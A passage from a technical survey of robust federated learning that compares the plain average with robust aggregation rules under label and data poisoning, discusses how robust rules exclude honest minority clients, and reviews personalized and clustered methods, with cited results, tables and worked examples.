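Many plausible attackers are weaker than the Byzantine model assumes. Suppose an organization trains a spam filter on its users' mailboxes, and a few users mark spam as legitimate. Their software still computes gradients correctly and sends them as instructed, so only the labels are wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that the plain average can defend against this kind of attack better than robust aggregators do.

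Their analysis uses two distances, both measured from the average honest gradient and valid for every θ:

- ξ is an upper limit on the distance to any honest client's gradient, so it measures heterogeneity.
- A is an upper limit on the distance to any poisoned client's gradient, so it measures how much disturbance the attackers can cause.

If a fraction δ of the clients are poisoned, the plain average over all clients is (1 − δ) times the honest average plus δ times the poisoned average. It therefore differs from the honest average by at most δA, and the error floor in the squared gradient is of order δ²A². This holds even if most clients are poisoned, although the error may then be large.

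A robust rule makes an error of at most ρξ, where ρ is a constant that depends on the rule, and its floor is of the order of ρ²ξ². Peng and colleagues show that the bounds for the robust rule and the plain average have equal hidden constants, so the plain average has the better guarantee whenever δA is smaller than ρξ. They also prove that no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most one third. The plain average therefore has a better bound than any robust rule if A is less than 1.25ξ with 10% poisoned clients, or less than 2.5ξ with 30%.

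A limit on A is realistic for many classifiers. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, the gradient for one example is at most twice as long as the input, whatever the label. If each honest client holds a different class, the honest gradients also lie far apart, and ξ is of the same order as A. A mislabelled client is then hardly more unusual than an honest one. The argument doesn't apply to least-squares regression, where a label can be any number and a client that reports a house price of a trillion dollars can produce an enormous gradient.

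Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below δ²·min(A², ξ²)/8 unless it knows which clients are poisoned. Like the earlier example, the proof uses two situations that look identical to the server. When A is at most of the order of ξ, the plain average matches this limit up to a constant factor. The trimmed mean's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is 1.6 when 10% of clients are poisoned and 6.3 when 30% are. Centered clipping's bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ, which is 10 when 10% are poisoned.

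The order δ²ξ² can describe the same error as the δG² of earlier sections, even though it looks smaller. In the example with nine honest clients at 0 and one at 10, ξ and G² are both 9, so with δ = 0.1, δ²ξ² is 0.81 and δG² is 0.9.

### How well does the plain average do in practice?

In the main experiment, ten clients trained a small neural network on MNIST. One client relabelled each digit d as 9 − d with a fixed probability, so a 2 might become a 7. The comparison also included the defences FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. LFighter clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser clusters because they probably come from label flippers.

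| α | Labels flipped at one client | Plain average | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
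| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

At α = 0.01, the plain average was the most accurate at all six flipping rates that Peng and colleagues tried. In this setting, using the trimmed mean lowered accuracy more than the attack did, since the trimmed mean reached 80.1% with no attack and the plain average reached 85.1% under the full attack.

With less extreme splits, the plain average can be a poor choice. At α = 0.1, it was 11 points behind FABA and LFighter when the poisoned client flipped every label. At α = 0.03, it also trailed LFighter by 11 points when every label was flipped, but it was ahead at every lower flipping rate. This broadly agrees with the theory, since the plain average should do best only when honest clients differ about as much as a poisoned client does. But an operator who can't inspect the data would struggle to tell whether a system is closer to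 α = 0.1 or to α = 0.01.

In the most extreme test, each of the ten clients held one class. Peng and colleagues measured ξ and A during training in this test and found them close, as the theory requires. The plain average did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it generally remained the best with two or three poisoned clients. No method reached the accuracy of training without an attack. Part of that loss was inevitable, because the poisoned client held all the training examples of its class and no honest client could supply correct labels for them.

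Peng and colleagues cite earlier work by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that the plain average was robust in production systems when fewer than 0.1% of clients were poisoned. The new experiments extend that finding to 10% and more, though with only ten clients and much simpler models.

### Attackers who can invent their data

An attacker who controls a phone can usually change the photos as well as their labels. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) consider attackers who follow the training procedure but use arbitrary data. They conclude that protection against arbitrary messages is not excessive for such attackers.

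They prove that data poisoning alone can force the excess loss of order δG²/μ that Karimireddy and colleagues derived for Byzantine clients, whichever of the usual algorithms is used, in which clients send messages based on gradients. They then show that the trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of this order even when attackers can send anything, provided that the loss doesn't curve much more steeply in some directions than in others. A method designed only for poisoned data could therefore improve the constants, but not the order of the worst-case error.

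The disagreement with Peng and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues limit the variance of the honest gradients but put no limit on the poisoned ones, so A can be infinite. A client that follows the procedure can then ruin the plain average with a single invented example, if that example is far enough away. Peng and colleagues exclude such clients by assuming that A is finite.

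The lower bound doesn't require extreme data. Its proof uses the same two groups of clients as the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues, with a gap of G/√δ between their gradients. If the smaller group is poisoned, the plain average moves the gradient by δ times this gap, or G√δ, so the squared error is δG². The plain average therefore has an error of the optimal order on the example that proves the limit. It needs replacing because the false data can lie further away in other cases.

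Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare false data concentrated at a few clients with false data spread over all of them. If f clients are entirely poisoned and, in addition, b of the m examples at every client are false, the unavoidable error is of the order of

(f/n)·G²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of gradients within one client's data. Suppose that 10% of all examples are false and that G² is nine times σ². Ignoring constants, the error is nine times as large if one client in ten is entirely poisoned as it is if one example in ten is false at every client. False examples scattered among a client's own data have to resemble that data to escape notice, whereas an entirely false client only has to resemble an unusual client.

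### Do arbitrary messages do more harm on new data?

The result from Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns the training loss. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* that the two kinds of attacker differ in how they affect a model's performance on data it hasn't seen.

They measure stability, meaning how much the model's loss on any example can change if someone replaces one honest training example. A very unstable algorithm may fit its training data well and still do badly on new data, because the difference in expected loss between the two can be as large as the instability. Suppose there are n − f honest clients with m examples each, and the loss is convex. After T rounds with step size γ, the bounds on the instability are

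- 2γC²T·(1/((n − f)m) + √κ) if attackers can send anything, and
- 2γC²T·(1/((n − f)m) + f/(n − f)) if they can only poison their data.

C limits the length of each example's gradient. The second bound applies to smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), a rule that averages the group of n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction.

κ is at least f/(n − 2f), so the extra term for arbitrary messages is at least √(f/(n − 2f)). The table compares this term with the extra term for poisoned data, for 20 clients.

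| Attackers out of 20 | Arbitrary messages: at least | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 2.12 | 0.82 |

More data at each client would not reduce either term. With two attackers and 1,000 examples per client, the part that shrinks with more data is only about 0.00006.

The gap arises because an attacker who sees every message can react to the replaced example. If the honest gradients change slightly, the attacker can choose a new message that makes the aggregation rule produce a quite different output. A client that only poisons its data must choose that data before training begins. Its messages are computed from that data and the current model, so small changes in the model produce only small changes in its messages.

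Boudou and colleagues prove that the order of the bound is tight for poisoned data. Their formula for arbitrary messages is an upper bound, and a larger upper bound doesn't by itself prove greater harm, so they designed an attack for a convex problem. It caused more instability and a larger gap between training and test performance than an optimal poisoning attack did. A later version of the work, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026), offers this difference as an explanation for experiments in which Byzantine clients did more damage on unseen data than the earlier theory had predicted.

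A system can therefore gain accuracy by forcing its attackers to be weaker. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. If a client had to prove that its inputs lie in a permitted range and that its updates come from a dataset it committed to at the start, it could no longer send arbitrary messages. In softmax regression, limiting the inputs also limits A, so even the plain average would have a guarantee. But these proofs can't establish that an X-ray carries the right diagnosis, so Boudou and colleagues recommend combining them with learning methods that tolerate false data.

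## Which honest clients does robust aggregation shut out?

When a robust rule lowers accuracy without an attack, it rarely affects all honest clients equally. Some lose almost nothing, while others lose nearly all their influence on the model. The clients most at risk are those whose data produce updates far from the others, because robust rules treat that distance as a sign that an update is malicious or faulty.

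### How a rare group loses its influence

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model with two parameters. The first matters for every patient and the second only for children. Eight general hospitals treat no children and send the gradient (1, 0). Two children's hospitals send (1, 5). The plain average is (1, 1), but the server uses a robust rule set to tolerate two attackers.

- Krum gives each general hospital a score of 0, because its six closest neighbours sent the same gradient. Each children's hospital scores 125. Krum therefore returns (1, 0), and so does MultiKrum, which averages the eight best-scoring gradients.
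- The coordinate-wise median of the second parameter is 0. The trimmed mean is also 0, because it drops the two largest values, and those are the two fives.
- Centered clipping, with a guess of (1, 0) and a radius of 1, shortens each children's hospital's deviation from 5 to 1 and returns (1, 0.2). If the hospitals keep sending the same gradients, the second value settles at 0.25, a quarter of the average.

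Under Krum and the median, the second parameter stays at its starting value, because the children's hospitals send the same 5 each round and both rules discard it each time. With clipping, the model still learns from these hospitals, but more slowly.

If a third children's hospital replaced one of the general hospitals, the trimmed mean would rise to 0.83, because trimming would remove only two of the three fives. The median and Krum would still return 0. The median stays at 0 until children's hospitals make up half of the group.

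*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* reports the same failure in a trained model. Six honest clients trained a small neural network to compute the logical OR of two bits. Only one client had examples of the input (0, 1), which made up half of its data. Krum and the trimmed mean both treated this client as malicious, and the model never learned the right answer for that input. The model was 50% accurate on that client's data, 100% on the other clients' data and 92% overall.

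### Rare classes and overall accuracy

Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar loss on MNIST with 20 clients and no attacker. They made the dataset imbalanced, so that each digit had only a fraction as many images as the digit before it. The table gives test accuracy when all clients' data came from the same distribution and when their distributions differed.

| Rule | Identically distributed data | Heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, bucketing in pairs |
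|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model that cannot read most digits can still reach 80% or 90% accuracy because the common digits account for most of the score.

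Suppose each digit is half as common as the one before it in both the training and test images. The three most common digits then make up about 88% of the images. A model that classifies those three perfectly and always gets the other seven wrong has an overall accuracy of about 88%, but only 30% if every digit counts equally.

Bucketing recovers much of the lost accuracy because it averages a rare client's update with a common one instead of leaving the two to compete. But overall accuracy cannot show how much accuracy has recovered on the rarest digits. With the same halving pattern, a model with 97.3% accuracy could still misread every image of the four rarest.

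### Which hospitals lose influence?

In the MNIST test, the clients that lost out held rare classes. Malkani's tests on real medical data show that the clients with the least influence can also be the largest. Malkani measured each hospital's relative influence, which is its share of the combined update divided by its share in a plain average. A value of 0 means the hospital contributes nothing to the combined update.

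The next table covers six centres that supplied skin lesion images. All six were honest, but the server was set up to handle one attacker. Balanced accuracy gives each type of lesion equal weight.

| Rule | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at the worst-off centre | Least influential centre | Its relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 43.8% | – | – |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% | Largest | 0.83 |
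| MultiKrum | 48.0% | 36.8% | Fourth largest | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% | Largest | 0.63 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3% | 37.1% | Largest | 0.48 |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% | Largest | 0.43 |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% | Largest | 0.00 |

Krum never used updates from the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images. MultiKrum completely excluded a different centre, yet overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The geometric median gave more influence to the smallest centre, which held 1.9% of the images, and accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

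On heart-disease records from four hospitals, by contrast, the smallest hospital lost the most influence. This Swiss hospital had 30 training patients, and the robust rules gave it between 49% and 66% of its normal influence. The distance of the hospitals' updates explains both results. On all three medical datasets that Malkani tested, the two medians, the trimmed mean and centered clipping gave less influence to hospitals with more distant updates. Those were the larger hospitals on two datasets and the smallest one on the heart records.

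A client that loses influence doesn't always lose accuracy. On the heart records, the coordinate-wise median halved the Swiss hospital's influence, but accuracy at the worst-off hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. A hospital can benefit from a model it contributed little to if the other hospitals' data also suit its patients.

Weighting hospitals by the number of records can make exclusion worse. If one hospital holds more than half of the data, a weighted median always returns that hospital's value. On the skin images, accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% with a weighted average to 43.1% with a weighted median. Each of the five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the collaboration, since the weighted median already excluded their data.

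Attackers can also harm one hospital without much effect on average accuracy. On the heart records, a version of ALIE with z = 1 was the mildest attack by average accuracy. Under the coordinate-wise median, however, it lowered accuracy at the worst-off honest hospital by 9.5 points, compared with 0.3 points under plain averaging.

### Clients are not demographic groups

Most of these results compare accuracy across clients, but laws against discrimination and many studies of fairness concern groups of people, such as women or members of an ethnic minority. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes performance fairness, which usually means similar accuracy across clients, from group fairness.

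A model can be equally accurate across clients but not across groups of patients, or the reverse. Suppose two hospitals each treat 50 men and 50 women. If the model is right for 95% of men and 75% of women at both hospitals, each hospital has 85% accuracy, but women get a much worse service. If the model is right for 95% of both men and women at one hospital and 75% of both at the other, accuracy is equal for men and women but not for the two hospitals.

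Group fairness has several definitions. As *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out, demographic parity requires the model to give a positive answer equally often in each group. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. For example, a diagnostic model must detect a disease equally often among sick men and sick women, and raise false alarms equally often among healthy men and healthy women.

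Excluding a client harms a demographic group mainly when that group's data are concentrated at a few clients. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe work by Touat and colleagues showing that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data* adds that such filtering makes the model worse, because it does not learn from those data.

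A filter has less to exclude when every client has a similar mix of people. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* measured the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon kinds of records in US census data, using ten clients whose data all came from the same distribution. The gap grew by a median of 0.5 percentage points with Krum and 2.0 with the trimmed mean.

It grew by 51.7 points with a defence called weak differential privacy, which clips updates and adds random noise. Overall accuracy also fell, from 84.8% to 75.7%. A model that predicts the lower income bracket for everyone would score about the same, so the defence may have destroyed most of what the model had learned.

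The paper cites earlier studies, including *Attack of the Tails* by Wang and colleagues (2020), that often found larger losses of fairness in realistic settings. The small gaps in the paper's own results are therefore weak evidence that Krum and the trimmed mean are safe for minorities in other settings.

Fairness scores can also mislead when the model is inaccurate. A classifier that is right half the time for both groups can score perfectly on equalized odds. *GuardFed* (2025) therefore compares fairness only above a minimum accuracy of 60% on COMPAS (a dataset about re-arrest) and 80% on the Adult census data.

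### Letting unusual clients in also lets attackers in

In the hospital example, the server could restore the children's hospitals' influence by raising the clipping radius from 1 to 5. It would then leave their deviations unclipped and compute the true average, (1, 1). But the server would have to apply the same radius to two attackers who sent the same gradients in their place, so they too would move the second parameter five times as far.

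Allouah and colleagues acknowledge in the impact statement of their paper on client sampling that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives. They describe the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness as fundamental.

Removing the defence does not protect minorities either, because an attacker can target them. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* tested an attack in which one malicious client out of ten raised accuracy on one part of the data and lowered it on the rest. The attacker predicts the other clients' combined update and sends a vector that cancels it and replaces the result with the attacker's chosen model.

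| Defence | Added accuracy gap, census data | Added accuracy gap, CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 points | 85.2 points | 17.9% |
| Krum | −1.7 points | 6.3 points | 63.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.8 points | 6.3 points | 63.1% |

Krum and the trimmed mean prevented most of the unfairness, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still far below the 92% they reached without an attack. The clients in this test had identically distributed data, so the honest clients differed less from one another than they would in many real systems. An operator with more diverse clients would have to weigh the harm from this attack against the harm from excluding honest clients.

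Methods designed for fairness can make poisoning more effective. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* explains that one of them, q-FFL, weights each client in proportion to its loss raised to a power q, so clients for which the model performs badly count for more. Suppose eight ordinary clients each have a loss of 0.5, while one client with rare data and one with false labels each have a loss of 2. With q = 1, the last two each receive 25% of the total weight, instead of the 10% they would receive under equal weighting. A rule that discards clients with high losses would exclude both.

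*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the conflict to the similar patterns of loss in clients with rare data and clients with mislabelled data. Methods that use only the loss therefore can't treat the two groups differently.

The same choice arises with detectors that remove suspicious clients. A common measure of their mistakes is the false-positive rate, the share of honest clients they flag. This rate can be low even when a detector excludes every client in a small group. If a detector always flags the two children's hospitals and never flags the other 98 honest clients, its false-positive rate is only 2%.

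*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that permanently removing flagged clients adds to the risk of excluding honest ones. If a detector had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest client in each round, independently of earlier rounds, it would have removed more than 99% of the honest clients after 500 rounds.

### Can a fairness-aware defence recognize an impostor?

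A useful remedy must admit an honest minority client and still stop an attacker who poses as one. One proposal is to judge each client's model by its effect on fairness instead of its distance from the other models. The server tests the model on chosen groups and rejects it if it widens the accuracy gap between them too much. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, this filter reduced the gap caused by the attack to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

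The filter can still reject an honest client. The paper shows this with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Only one client in six had the input (0, 1), and the final model reached 75% accuracy on that client's data but 100% on the others'. Learning something new can lower accuracy or fairness for a few rounds before it helps, but the filter measures only the effect on the next round. It also checks only the groups that the server has chosen, so an attacker can target a different group.

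A server can give a client less weight instead of rejecting it. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) does this using each client's equal opportunity difference F, the gap between two groups' true-positive rates under that client's model. Each client's weight is proportional to η − F, where η is slightly above 1, so every client keeps some weight but those with larger gaps get less.

Suppose one of three clients has F = 0.85 and the others have F = 0.22. With η = 1.01, the first client's weight is 0.16/1.74, or about 9%, instead of a third. An older method, FairFed, compares each client's score with the average score. Trivedi and colleagues prove that an attacker can keep a high weight under FairFed by matching that average, which does not work under Fairis. On credit data from Taiwan, an attacker's accuracy looked normal, but Fairis gave it 41% to 54% less weight than a control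 that ignored the clients' sizes.

However, clients calculate F themselves, and the guarantee assumes that they report it honestly. If the first client reports 0 instead of 0.85, its weight rises to 39%, more than either honest client has. Honest clients with few minority patients may also lose weight by chance. If a hospital has only four sick patients from one group, each one that the model misses can change F by 0.25. Fairis also gives no protection when the honest clients' models are already as unfair as the attacker's.

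Combining a fairness method with a robust rule does not reliably stop attackers who target both accuracy and fairness. *GuardFed* tested such attacks against fairness methods, robust rules and a hybrid of the two. None defended effectively, and unfairness still increased under the hybrid.

Another option is to select honest clients by their past participation, as *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) describes. A client's record can reveal a sudden change in behaviour, but an impostor that trains correctly on invented data has a record as consistent as an honest minority client's.

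A history of past scores may even count against an honest client. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Krum's scores ranked some honest clients below others round after round, although the data had been divided at random. Averaging those rankings over time would strengthen the evidence that these clients were unusual, but it wouldn't show whether they were honest.

The server needs evidence about a client's actual data to recognize an impostor. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) assumes that the server has a small trusted sample from each client's distribution. Clients send processed or synthetic data once, and the server uses the trusted samples to choose client weights that make the model accurate and fair. In the paper's experiments, this method worked even when most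 clients were unreliable.

This can expose an impostor only if the server obtains the sample independently, for example by auditing a hospital's records, because an attacker who supplies its own sample can invent that too. The suggested sample size is about 0.5% of each client's data, which is five records for a hospital with 1,000 patients but less than one for the Swiss hospital with 30 training patients.

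## Do personalized or clustered models resolve the conflict?

An unusual client is a problem because one model has to serve everyone. In the earlier example, with nine clients at 0 and a tenth at 10, the server had to choose a single answer, which would be wrong if it misjudged the tenth client. If each client has its own model, the nine can use 0 and the tenth can use 10, and the server doesn't have to decide whether the tenth is lying.

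The simplest way to personalize models is for every client to train alone. Other clients then can't corrupt its model or help improve it, so a hospital with 30 patients will learn little. Most personalized methods therefore let a client use some information from the others. Using more of it reduces the random error that comes from having little data, but it also exposes the client to attackers and pulls its model towards those of clients with different data.

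### Staying close to a shared model

Ditto, a method from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, trains a shared model w in the usual way. Each client also trains a personal model v, which minimizes

Lᵢ(v) + (λ/2)·‖v − w‖².

The first part is the client's own loss, and the second penalizes moving away from the shared model w. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and as λ grows its personal model approaches w.

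Suppose a client's loss is ½(v − 10)² and the shared model w is at 0. Ditto pulls the personal model v toward w with strength λ, so the best personal model is (10 + λw)/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 for λ = 0.1 and 5 for λ = 1. The shared model has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If attackers push it to −1,000, the personal model with λ = 0.1 moves to about −82. Ditto reduces the effect of an error in the shared model, but that effect can still grow without limit.

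Li and colleagues tested Ditto on FEMNIST. The table gives the average accuracy over honest clients, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. TERM is a fairness method that gives more weight to clients with high losses.

| Attack | Shared model, plain average | Training alone | TERM | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% (11) | 62.8% (15) | 80.9% (11) | 83.4% (9) |
| Random labels at 50% of clients | 72.7% (12) | 62.7% (14) | 56.2% (13) | 76.2% (11) |
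| Random labels at 80% of clients | 57.4% (15) | 60.7% (14) | 47.8% (12) | 67.2% (13) |
| Greatly enlarged updates from 20% of clients | 31.4% (13) | 62.0% (14) | 29.9% (11) | 61.3% (13) |

Ditto was the most accurate in the first three rows and usually had the smallest differences between clients. But under the enlarged updates it did no better than training alone, so collaboration no longer helped. Across all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust rule. Part of this lead comes from personalization, since Ditto also beat the shared model by three points without any attack.

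The server can also train Ditto's shared model with a robust method. When 10% of clients sent enlarged updates, clipping the updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. He, Chen and Zhang (2024) argue in *FedAA* that the shared model's robustness matters most, because without it personal models can collapse under strong attacks such as sign flipping. Their method adjusts each client's weight according to the shared model's accuracy on a validation set of 100 to 1,000 examples, so the server needs trusted data.

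### How much should a client collaborate?

The best degree of collaboration is easiest to work out when clients are estimating averages. Suppose each client has m values with variance σ² and estimates the true average of its own distribution. If it works alone, its expected squared error is V = σ²/m. Let H be the variance of the true averages across honest clients.

With no attackers, Li and colleagues' best setting is λ = V/H, which gives the shared model a weight of V/(V + H). Clients should therefore rely on one another more when their own data are noisy (large V) and their true averages are close together (small H). The formula also covers attackers, but only mild ones whose values scatter evenly around the honest average and mostly cancel out.

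Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, allow attackers to send anything. Each client combines its own average with the output of a robust rule F:

estimate = (1 − c)·(own average) + c·F(all clients' averages).

The collaboration level c runs from 0, for working alone, to 1, for full collaboration. With many honest clients, the level that minimizes their bound on the squared error is approximately

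c = V / ((1 + κ)V + D² + κH),

where D is the distance from the client's true average to the honest clients' average. For a typical client, D² is about H, and the formula becomes V/(V + H) divided by 1 + κ. Without attackers κ can be zero, and the result is the same as Ditto's.

The main simulation had 600 clients, 100 of them Byzantine. Each honest client had 20 values with a standard deviation of 15, so V = 225/20 = 11.25. The true averages had a standard deviation of 2, so H = 4. With the smallest possible κ, which is 100/400 = 0.25, the best level is 11.25/(1.25 × 15.25), or 0.59. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

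| Situation | Best collaboration level c |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.59 |
| No attackers | 0.74 |
| 150 attackers | 0.49 |
| All honest clients have the same true average | 0.80 |
| True averages twice as spread out | 0.33 |
| 200 values per client instead of 20 | 0.18 |
| A client whose true average is 10 from the honest average | 0.10 |

At the best level, the bound is (1 − c) times the bound for working alone. With 150 attackers, the formula predicts that collaboration cuts the error by 49%. In the simulation, where the attackers used sign flipping, the best level cut it by 50%.

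The last row describes the kind of client that a robust rule tends to exclude from a shared model. With personalization, this client does not have to use a model made for others, but collaborating improves its bound by only 10%. It must also detect that it is unusual. The researchers calculated c from the true variances, which a real client would have to estimate from messages that attackers can falsify.

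For two-class classification with smooth, strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues bound how much a client's expected loss exceeds the best possible. Apart from a part that disappears with more training, the bound has three terms:

- 5Lc²κG²/μ², the effect of the attackers
- 2cΦ, the effect of differences between clients, where Φ limits how far any model's expected loss on the client's own distribution can be from its average over the honest clients
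- a sampling error, which shrinks as the client uses more of the others' data.

The first term contains c², so a client that halves its collaboration cuts the attackers' effect to a quarter. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best level is

c ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)·G²),

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. P measures the complexity of the model. Suppose P = 10, Φ = 0.05, G² = 1 and one client in ten is Byzantine. A client with 1,000 examples should then use c = 0.5. With 4,000 examples the numerator is zero, so the client should train alone even if there are no attackers. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because the formula omits the constants.

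Tests with 20 clients used NNM and the trimmed mean to defend against sign flipping. With nine attackers, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on the clients' own test data. On MNIST, when clients had little data and three or six of the 20 were attackers, an intermediate level of collaboration did better than full collaboration or none.

The method requires many gradient computations because every client acts as the server for its own model. In each round, every one of the 20 clients needs a gradient from each of the other 19, which makes 380 gradients instead of 20. Allouah and colleagues designed the method to study the trade-off and acknowledge that it may be too inefficient for large systems.

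### Sharing only part of the model

Clients with different models may still share some structure. Suppose one client's data follow y = 2(x₁ + 3x₂) and another's follow y = −5(x₁ + 3x₂). No single linear model fits both, but both depend on the same quantity, x₁ + 3x₂. The clients can learn the coefficient 3 together, and each can fit its own multiplier, 2 or −5, locally.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, from September 2026, applies this idea to neural networks. The shared part, called the representation, turns an input into a list of features. Each client's own part, its head, combines the features into a prediction. A round of training has three steps:

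1. Each client fits its head to one batch of its data while the representation stays fixed.
2. It computes the gradient of the representation on a second batch and sends the server a running average of these gradients.
3. The server combines the averages with a robust rule and updates the representation.

If one representation suits every honest client, then at that representation, with well-fitted heads, all their gradients are zero apart from noise. This is the assumption that one model fits everyone, applied to only part of the model, so it is easier to satisfy. The paper proves that the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

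Δ₀/√T + κσ²·(p/(m(n − f)) + h/m) + (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/(n − f))·s²/√T,

up to logarithms. Here Δ₀ depends on the starting point, T is the number of rounds, m is the batch size, and p and h measure the complexity of the representation and the heads. The noise in the labels has variance σ², and s² measures the noise in the gradients. Every term shrinks with more rounds or more data, so differences between clients leave no error floor.

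The proof requires a good starting representation, new data in every round and a sufficiently small κ. It also requires the honest clients to provide enough information about every part of the representation. If only two of 18 honest hospitals use a feature, the average loss is much flatter in the corresponding direction and κ must be much smaller, so rare data are still harder to protect.

The experiments used 50 honest and five Byzantine clients per round, with NNM followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. Under the mimic attack, personal heads raised accuracy from about 47% with one shared model to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, and from about 70% to 92.5% on FEMNIST. The gains under ALIE were similar. The CIFAR-10 gain is less impressive than it looks because each client had only two of the ten classes. A client could be right about half the time by always guessing one of them, so personal heads would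 help greatly even without attackers. A comparison with clients training alone would separate the benefit of collaboration from that of the heads.

The gain was smaller on a regression task in which each of 139 clients was a school and the model predicted exam scores. There, the shared representation reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 18% under the ALIE attack but by only about 3.5% under the mimic attack.

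### Training one model per group

Clustering is useful when clients fall into distinct groups, such as general and children's hospitals. Each group trains its own model, and its members borrow only from one another. Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, do this in three stages:

1. Each client trains a model alone and sends it to the server.
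2. The server sorts the models into K clusters. It repeatedly assigns each model to the nearest cluster centre and recalculates the centres, ignoring models that lie far from the cluster's geometric median.
3. Each cluster trains its own model with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

The second stage works only if the groups are far enough apart. The proof requires the true centres to be at least a constant times σ√K apart, where σ is the typical noise in the models that clients train alone. When each client has little data, σ is large and the groups are hard to tell apart. The clustering also needs starting centres that are less than half the required separation from the true ones. Otherwise, with two centres and honest groups at 0 and 10, a few attackers at 1,000 could take over one centre and leave both honest groups to share the other.

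*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that clustering can also fail without attackers. Some methods keep several models and let each client pick the one with the lowest loss. Suppose one client's optimum is −0.5 and another's is 0.5, with equally steep losses, and the two starting models are at −1.5 and 0. Both clients pick the model at 0, where their gradients cancel, so it never moves and the clients never separate.

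In their own method, every client looks for its own group. It sends its model to all the others, receives their gradients at that model, and combines them with the same formula as the truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores gradients outside a radius τ. Here the formula starts from the client's own gradient instead of a median. An honest client can trust that gradient, however unusual its data are. In the earlier hospital example, the second gradient was 5 at two children's hospitals and 0 at eight general ones. With a radius of 2, a children's hospital keeps its value of 5 and ignores the zeros.

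Suppose a group has h honest members with noise variance σ², and different groups' gradients are at least Δ apart. If members have identically distributed data, the expected squared error in the group's gradient is at most of the order of

σ²/h + σ³/Δ + δσΔ.

The first term is the error the group would have if its members were known and there were no attackers. The second is the error added by having to find the members, and the third is the attackers' effect. For two groups of similar size, G² is of order Δ², so one shared model would have an error floor of order δΔ². Clustering reduces the attackers' effect by a factor of about Δ/σ. If all members of a group share an optimum and the batches are large enough, their model can converge to a point where the gradient is zero.

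In a test on MNIST with four groups of 75 clients, with the digits rotated by a different angle for each group, the method reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 71.3% when each client trained alone and 62.0% for Ditto with λ = 1. A method that knew the true groups reached 84.7%, so having to find the groups lowered accuracy by about nine points. Tuning λ would have reduced Ditto to training alone, because one shared model was of little use to any group.

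### When attackers join a small group

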